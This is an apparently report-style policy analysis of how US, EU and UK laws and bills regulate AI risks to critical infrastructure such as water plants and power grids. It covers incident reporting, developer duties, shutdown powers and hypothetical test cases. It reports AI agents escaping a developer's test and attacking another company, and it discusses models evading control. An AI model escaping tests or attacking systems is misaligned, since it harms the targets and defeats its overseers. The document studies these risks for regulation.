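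The 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which defines critical infrastructure by its role in providing essential services, covers hazards other than cyberattacks, from floods to sabotage. An organisation has nine months to assess its risks after its government notifies it that it is critical, and it must take resilience measures starting a month later. Governments had until July 2026 to identify these organisations, so many of the duties will begin only in 2027. The required measures include ways to keep the service going after a failure, which would also help if an AI model caused the failure.

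Banks, insurers and other financial firms have had their own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), since January 2025. They must test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers on which a large part of the industry depends, then oversee those suppliers directly. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

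Of these rules, only the AI Act sets duties specifically for AI in infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. Tools used solely for cybersecurity and models that only forecast demand would usually not count, even though a bad forecast can leave a water tank empty. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to monitor the system, and report serious incidents.

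Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the operator of a new AI safety system has to rely on its contract and on older safety law. Italy has introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law most relevant to the July attacks, applies to manufacturers of digital products, including PLCs, but not to operators or AI developers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The main product requirements start in December 2027 and include secure default settings. A PLC that ships with the same password as every other unit would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

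Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that companies supplying or using AI agents can be subject to the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, data protection law, NIS2 and DORA, depending on what the agent does and where. Since so much law can already apply, it is fair to ask what another duty would add before creating it.

### The United Kingdom

Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required British providers of energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure to secure their systems and report incidents. A 2020 review found that the regulations were raising standards but that sectors applied them inconsistently. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* now calls them out of date.

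The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing infrastructure rules to data centres, managed IT providers and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, such as electric car charging networks. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains why by citing the attack on Synnovis, a pathology provider for the National Health Service. The attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million. The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming.

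In October ministers decided to use this infrastructure bill to deal with AI agents. The minister for AI told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks from their technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled its amendment on 19 October.

Commentators disagree about how far the amendment would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish them for refusing. She adds that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model or built on its open weights. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent,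 and thinks this power doesn't go far enough. Both are opinion pieces, and Miller's company earns its money by monitoring AI agents.

Miller's reading is closer to the aim reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, to understand how AI incidents happen and stop them recurring. But much will depend on secondary legislation that nobody has written yet. According to Miller, when an MP asked which incidents the clause would cover, the minister had no example ready and suggested he might reply by letter. Smith's critical supplier label fits a developer that sells a service to an energy company much better than one whose model the company downloaded without telling anybody.

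Smith also warns that regulation deprives Britain of early access to the best models. She cites GovAI's finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Early access matters to defenders, who want the models for finding flaws. But the UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain the British figure.

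The government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a "kill switch", arguing that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, TechRadar reported in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. But ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

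### Who has to report

Incident reporting is the duty that all these regimes share, and comparing them exposes a common feature.

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Bulk power companies | 1 hour after identifying a reportable incident | Yes |
| TSA directives | Designated pipeline operators | 24 hours | Yes |
| CIRCIA | About 316,000 US entities, as proposed | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | No |
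| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours | Yes, through national laws |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Organisations that governments identify as critical | 24 hours | Being phased in |
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours | Yes |
| UK bill | Essential services, data centres, IT providers | 24 hours | No |

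Nearly every rule in the table requires a report from the victim or, in one case, from the maker of the flawed product. None requires an organisation to report because its own software attacked someone else. That made sense when the attacker was always a criminal, who would not have reported the attack.

### How well the rules work

The best evidence on compliance comes from US water systems. The EPA found that more than 70 per cent of the systems it inspected had violated the duty to assess risks and plan for emergencies, which demands very little for a security rule. Inspectors also found default passwords, a single login shared by a whole staff, and former employees who still had access. The EPA didn't pick the systems at random, so the share among all systems could be lower. CyberScoop reports that about 80 per cent of all US water systems lack basic cyber hygiene, but its source is a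 senator's press release.

The EPA has few resources to correct these violations. In 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with them to remove 350 vulnerabilities, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. If the 70 per cent figure held for all of the roughly 4,950 systems that the assessment rule covers, about 3,500 would be in violation, and at 277 a year the EPA would need more than 12 years to reach them. This comparison is rough because a violation and a vulnerability aren't the same thing.

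Many utilities couldn't comply with much stricter rules. Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, told a conference that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees who cover several jobs (MeriTalk, 2026). The EPA announced $11.75 million in grants for ten projects, but only midsize and large systems are eligible, and the money also has to cover extreme weather.

In the electricity sector, the regulator has the authority to enforce security standards. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations. The size of the fine suggests that the standards are serious, but even serious standards don't seem to guarantee compliance. No cyberattack has ever blacked out the US grid, though the standards aren't the only reason. Grid companies are also richer than town waterworks and harder to damage.

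EU governments had until October 2024 to put the NIS2 directive into national law. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they still hadn't fully done so. It is too early to say whether the directive prevents attacks.

The UK's new bill doesn't regulate the public sector's own security, so it might not have helped with the country's most prominent AI-related incident of the autumn. In late November a cyberattack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, though benefits and pensions continued as normal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but investigators had not finished their work. Written evidence to the UK Parliament accepted the bill's focus on private operators but identified a gap in accountability. It suggested using the bill's reporting requirement to show Parliament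 how resilient public bodies are.

### What changed after the water attacks

The main US response to the July attacks was to help utilities. Project Watershed 250, the free Texas pilot, began in San Antonio on 31 August. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that thirteen companies were providing the services, including Google, Microsoft, Dragos and Forescout. The White House had already been developing the project for months before the attacks.

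The project addresses the right problem, but it will be hard to tell whether it worked. MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas* reports that the official announcement didn't say how many utilities would join or when the pilot would end. Sabin gives its length as six months. MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called it a 60-day pilot in September, when he also announced plans to extend the approach to other sectors. The 31 million Texans mentioned in Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) include everyone who depends on the state's water systems, whether or not their utility takes part. The utilities that most need help may also be too short-staffed to apply.

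A stronger proposal before Congress, a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff, would address both the lack of authority and the lack of money. It would create tiered security standards for water systems and provide $600 million a year, about 50 times the EPA's $11.75 million. Split evenly among about 50,000 systems, the $600 million would give each one $12,000 a year, which is too little to hire a security specialist but might pay for an outside firm to monitor its network.

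None of these measures places a duty on AI developers, and such a duty wasn't needed to address the July attacks. The law didn't require utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet, and many utilities lacked the staff to do so unprompted.

### Where operator duties run out

The case for relying on operators to stop AI-assisted attacks is good but incomplete. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in such attacks from September 2026, but said they exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary ones lacked. The attacks were, however, faster, more persistent and cheaper. An operator that fixes its weaknesses is safer from all of these attackers, whatever model they use. But the rules may need to require faster action, because checking for updates every 35 days is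 slow if a model can turn a newly published flaw into an attack the same day.

Operators can't fix flaws they don't know about. The EU now requires manufacturers to report flaws that are under attack, but the United States has no general equivalent. Operators also can't see who else an attacker is targeting, whereas Anthropic could in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic chose to notify the affected organisations, but no sector rule would have required it to warn a water utility. A narrow duty to warn would fill this gap in the law, except when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

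The coverage objection fails most clearly for unauthorised agents. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, no security rule for a bank, a pipeline or a water plant governed how OpenAI ran that test. CIRCIA, as CISA drafted it, would not have closed the gap, because it would require a company to report substantial harm to its own systems. Hugging Face might have had to report the attack as the victim, but OpenAI would have had no duty under that rule to report it as the source. The UK amendment is an attempt to close this gap within infrastructure law, at least after an incident. It may not cover near misses, which Miller says companies would report voluntarily if at all. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that the government plans to look at how to identify and report near misses.

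An AI agent that escapes a test can try many targets, and securing tens of thousands of utilities against it is slower than containing that one test. More funding or better enforcement for utilities would still leave the developer's conduct unregulated.

The objection to putting legal duties on model developers is strongest when an operator's own AI fails, because the operator chooses what the system may control and its regulator knows which mistakes are dangerous. The pipeline rule on manual fallback would also work for water systems, without a definition of AI. The gap is in information from suppliers, since an operator can't plan for a model's limits if the supplier never disclosed them. The EU AI Act will partly fix this for safety components, because it requires sellers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their parts suppliers covering the information they need. American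 operators have to negotiate for this information themselves.

Ordinary sector rules do not easily address shared dependence, because each operator can comply fully while all of them rely on the same model. Financial regulation has a way to deal with this. DORA's registers let supervisors see the concentration, and Britain has a similar scheme, under which the Treasury recently designated five more critical third parties, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. If most banks came to depend on one AI model, supervisors could bring its developer under oversight without any law on frontier AI.

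Water and electricity regulators could copy the British scheme for overseeing third parties that supply financial firms, and the UK bill's power to designate critical suppliers is a step in that direction. But the scheme covers only the specific services that third parties provide to financial firms. Regulators could require an AI company to keep the banks' model running, but the scheme would not cover what the same company's agents did in a test or what a criminal asked the same model to do.

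## Laws and bills that place duties on model developers

Some legislatures have written rules for model developers to cover what the rules for utilities and banks leave out. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted such rules. Congress had not, though its members had produced several bills and drafts.

These texts differ in which developers they cover, what harm counts, what the developer has to do, and who enforces it. Small differences in wording matter a lot, because a text about attacks on critical infrastructure and a text about attacks without human supervision can treat the same blackout quite differently. The texts also differ in legal force. A law binds developers, a bill is before a legislature, a draft is a proposal not yet introduced, and a pledge is voluntary.

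### SB 1047 and the veto

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses of the legislature but never became law. It dealt with infrastructure much more directly than the law that eventually took its place. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them.

The bill's central term, "critical harm", covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. It also covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and equally large harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

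The infrastructure clause was broad in two ways. It counted a "series of cyberattacks" together, so the losses from attacks on many small utilities could add up to $500 million. It also referred to damage in general rather than damage to property, so the cost of lost service might also have counted. However, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model.

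The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill also addressed shared dependence to a limited extent, by requiring developers to consider whether shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure before doing so.

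The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation hurt people, harmed property or threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

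Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and gave as an example the work state agencies were already doing to analyse the threats AI posed to California's critical infrastructure.

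Newsom's objection about size has held up fairly well. Open-weight models now reach a given level of hacking skill some months after the best closed models, and some are much cheaper to run. A size threshold still covers the models that reach each level first, which gives defenders some warning, but it has to be kept up to date. The objection can't fully explain his veto, though, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The more important difference is that the later law requires much less of the companies it covers.

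His point about high-risk settings is right for a utility that installs a faulty controller, where the risk depends almost entirely on what the AI is connected to, but it doesn't apply to an agent that escapes during a test, since nobody has deployed it. In 2024 there was little evidence that a model could carry out a long cyberattack. The cyber range results of 2026 provide some of the evidence he asked for, at least on hacking skill.

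### What SB 53 covers

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and a new bill was intended to implement their recommendations. A California Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

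The harm threshold has two parts, and a risk must meet both to count as catastrophic. The first is size: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The second is the model's conduct, which has to be one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
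- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 never mentions critical infrastructure. It covers an attack on a power grid only as a cyberattack, and only if nobody is meaningfully supervising the model. This excludes most of what a saboteur would do with an AI assistant. The phrase "single incident" narrows the law further. If attackers hit 40 water systems over a weekend, a developer could argue that these were 40 incidents, none of which came close to the $1 billion damage threshold.

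The law is less clear on whether lost service counts as property damage. It defines property as "tangible or intangible property", excludes any fall in the value of shares, and has no provision on lost service. Spoiled food and a burnt-out transformer are clearly property damage, but the sales a shop loses during a power cut probably aren't. California's courts draw a similar line in negligence cases. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover income they had lost when residents moved away, because their losses were purely economic. The legislature saw a need to exclude share values, which suggests that "intangible property" might otherwise include some financial losses, but lost sales still seem more likely to fall outside the definition.

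This changes how many households a blackout has to affect. At the earlier figure of $576 per household for two days without power, total losses reach $1 billion when about 1.7 million households are affected. If only a tenth of those losses were property damage, a share chosen for illustration, about 17 million households would have to be affected for property damage alone to reach $1 billion.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, but it closes a loophole in SB 1047 that could have let information available from a smaller AI model count as public. Under SB 53, the information has to be available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. A controller manual on the manufacturer's website would still count as public, but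 an attack plan that a model assembles from 20 such manuals might not.

The duties are mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model's parameters from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. That last duty is valuable for infrastructure because it explicitly covers models that evade oversight inside the company. But the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a developer with a vague framework can easily comply.

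SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for some time about whether that test was met, so it is poorly suited to urgent reporting.

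Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that counts as large.

### Other state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely after changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated in late 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. New York will therefore have one regulator that knows something about both the developers and an industry their models could disrupt.

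Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The bill passed only weeks before a major federal draft that June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes that, unlike SB 53, it requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An audit can't make up for a framework that promised too little, but it makes false claims about compliance much riskier. Connecticut took a narrower approach, with rules on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

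California added its own laws on AI auditing in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for state-supervised private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. Such measures can make audits more trustworthy, but they do less to protect infrastructure unless another rule requires developers to commission audits. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

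### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act imposes two relevant sets of duties. The first covers AI used as a safety component in infrastructure and falls mainly on the companies that supply and operate those systems. The second, in force since August 2025, falls on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

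Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The risks listed in its preamble include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. A developer must test its model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and, since August 2026, has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

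The Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's rules. Developers who follow it assess whether a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The code applies whether or not a person is directing the attack, so the EU's rules reach assisted attacks that fall outside SB 53.

The reporting duty fits infrastructure incidents less well. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to property, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. But the developer of the *model* has to report it. A system is the finished product, such as a control-room assistant, and the developer of the underlying model may never learn that the assistant misled someone at a water plant.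 The word "irreversible" is another problem. Braham had its treatment plant running again in about 90 minutes, and nearly every outage on record ended within days. Read literally, the definition leaves out most infrastructure failures unless they also cause another listed harm, such as death or serious property damage. The code's two-day deadline for reporting an irreversible disruption would therefore rarely apply.

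### Federal bills, drafts and pledges

No federal law places a frontier safety duty on developers. Tam describes the current administration as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. It is a public pledge, so nobody can fine a company for breaking it, but a breach would embarrass the company and give Congress a reason to act.

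The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its duties increase with company size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A company that spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. At $10 billion, it would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. Both upper tiers also have a revenue test.

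The bill copies SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but makes two changes that matter for infrastructure. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the kinds of conduct that count, so an attack can qualify even if a person directs it. The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, though, so it's unclear whether a script that locks utilities out of their controllers would be one. It also makes loss of control of a model a reportable incident even if it injures nobody. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

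Verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible test, and under it developers would get credit for helping utilities find flaws in their own systems. But assessors would need a probability of catastrophe, and published guesses about large cyberattacks differ by a factor of dozens, so two competent assessors could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

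The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the secretary makes a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's other rules. The developer could demand a hearing, but courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model from defenders for several weeks.

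Newsom's objection applies to one of the bill's provisions, which would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. If smaller models became able to attack a grid, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report covered incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

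Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would probably not cover that breach. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the agents escaped from a test. It also covers systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased. The testing exclusion has a good purpose, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and the department doesn't need a report each time, but it would be better if it applied only while the agent stays inside the test. The bill also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

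In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care. Stan (2026) wrote in September, in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

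Nobody had published the text of the Senate draft by then, so it was unclear what it would cover. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final text is limited to those, its duty of care might not cover a cyberattack on a power grid, even though the duty sounds broad.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft builds on an earlier Anthropic framework, which covers only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million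 in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

The draft's power to suspend a model is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable risk of soon causing death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in who can stop its releases and how hard that is. But requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard for such a costly power, provided the judge can act within hours when an agent has already escaped its developer's control.

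| Text | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Harm that counts | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed bill | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million, including from infrastructure attacks | Reasonable care; audits; no unreasonably risky release | California attorney general |
| SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Over 50 people or $1 billion in property | Publish and follow a safety framework | California attorney general |
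| EU AI Act | Law | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk, with no fixed amount | Test models and reduce risks | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Framework, audits, verification | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Training cost over $100 million, with a revenue test | Catastrophic incidents outside testing | Keep a working shutdown | Homeland Security |
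| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Very large models, with a revenue or spending test | For a halt, over 50 people or $1 billion | Testing, safety plans, outside review | Commerce Department, through a court |

### Pre-emption and the new Congress

The hardest political question has been whether federal law should override state law, which is known as pre-emption. Developers sell the same model nationwide and would rather follow one set of rules. States respond that they acted while Congress did not.

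In the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three states' frontier developer laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office preferred to say the laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing laws from displacing them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one.

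The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban in July. Under the Act, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Trahan's summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the clause's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the new version without endorsing it.

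On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that reversed the clause. Federal law would now displace only state laws that are less protective. Her revision would also expand incident reporting. She had not released new bill text by late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

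The original clause would have done little harm to infrastructure protection at first, because the FRONTIER Act covers more attacks and more incidents than SB 53 does. The harm would have come later, because legislators keep finding that their definitions miss the latest incident, and under a federal ceiling only Congress could correct them. A federal floor avoids this problem by letting states go further, but it gives developers less of the uniformity that persuaded some of them to accept federal rules.

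The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for some kind of federal law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act and expects frontier safety to be a priority, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in the new Congress, wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which any bill that hasn't passed has to start again.

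Despite their large new majorities, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill under the Senate's usual rules. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. These requirements favour duties that both parties already support, such as incident reporting and audits. States may act first, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is about to take a seat in the House.

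### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases make the definitions easier to judge. In the first, a criminal group uses a frontier model to plan and run an attack that leaves a million households without power for two days. In the second, an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a water treatment plant and shuts it down, leaving the town without water for a day. In the third, a utility's own AI controller mistakes a burst pipe for heavy demand and drains the tank.

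These laws and bills mostly apply before anything goes wrong. They require a developer to look for risks of a certain kind and size, so we can ask whether the developer would have had to plan for a case like this one, and then whether it would have had to report it.

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed bill) | SB 53 (law) | Anthropic's proposal (private draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a model to cause a two-day blackout | Probably covered | Probably not | Unclear, and the loss may be too small |
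| An unsupervised agent shuts down a plant | Covered for reporting, but too small to be a critical harm | The right conduct, but probably too little harm | The right conduct, but probably too little harm |
| An operator's AI controller fails | Only in an extreme case | Not covered | Probably not |

SB 1047 fits the blackout best. The target is critical infrastructure, and the model either ran the attack or gave instructions for it. If the instructions were precise and not already public, the only doubt is whether the damage reaches the bill's $500 million threshold. At $10 per kWh the blackout costs $576 million, but published values for lost electricity put the cost anywhere from about $75 million to $2 billion. A developer can't know in advance which figure a court would accept. This uncertainty might not matter much before release, because a model that can help black out one million households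 can probably help black out two million.

SB 53 does not cover the same attack, mainly because people directed it. The law could still apply if the group left its agents to run alone, as the attackers in Taiwan may have done for part of their campaign, because a prosecutor could then argue that there was no meaningful human oversight. And if the developer promised in its own framework to guard against human-directed attacks, the attorney general can penalise it for breaking that promise. Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks among the risks that can justify a halt, but it also borrows language from California. If it borrowed the condition about oversight, it has the same gap for attacks that people direct.

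All three texts cover cyberattacks by unsupervised models in some form, so the runaway agent's conduct is of a kind they address. But a day without water in one town costs far less than the $500 million or $1 billion thresholds and probably injures fewer than 50 people. SB 1047 addressed this gap by giving developers 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An agent that has just switched off a treatment plant surely meets that condition. Under SB 53, the developer may have nothing to report unless somebody was hurt. Anthropic's draft requires reports of major safety incidents, but the text is private, so outsiders can't tell whether a shutdown at one small plant would count. The shutdown might still help the Commerce Department convince a judge that something worse was close.

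The faulty controller mostly falls outside all three. If it runs on a small model trained to forecast water demand, the model is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so they don't cover it. If it runs on a frontier model, the failure is still an error that involves no attack or evasion of control, so SB 53 doesn't apply, and Anthropic's power to halt probably wouldn't either. SB 1047 might have covered an extreme case under its category of other grave harms, but only if the failure was comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage and the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it. The EU's rules for safety components might cover this controller from December 2027, but they would apply to the company that sold it and the utility that put it into operation.

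## Whether safeguards at the developer reduce the risk

The duties that laws and bills on frontier models place on developers are mostly to test their models, guard against misuse and report what goes wrong. These duties are justified only if developers can prevent harm that utilities couldn't prevent themselves. Unlike a utility, a developer can learn what a new model can do before any attacker has it, and can see when one customer is using the model against many targets. Neither ability helps if the attacker runs another developer's model on a private machine or doesn't need a model.

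### Testing and restricted release

A capability test can reduce the risk through the developer's response to it. If the developer withholds the model, or the dangerous part of it, after a worrying result, someone planning an intrusion into a water plant has to work with something weaker.

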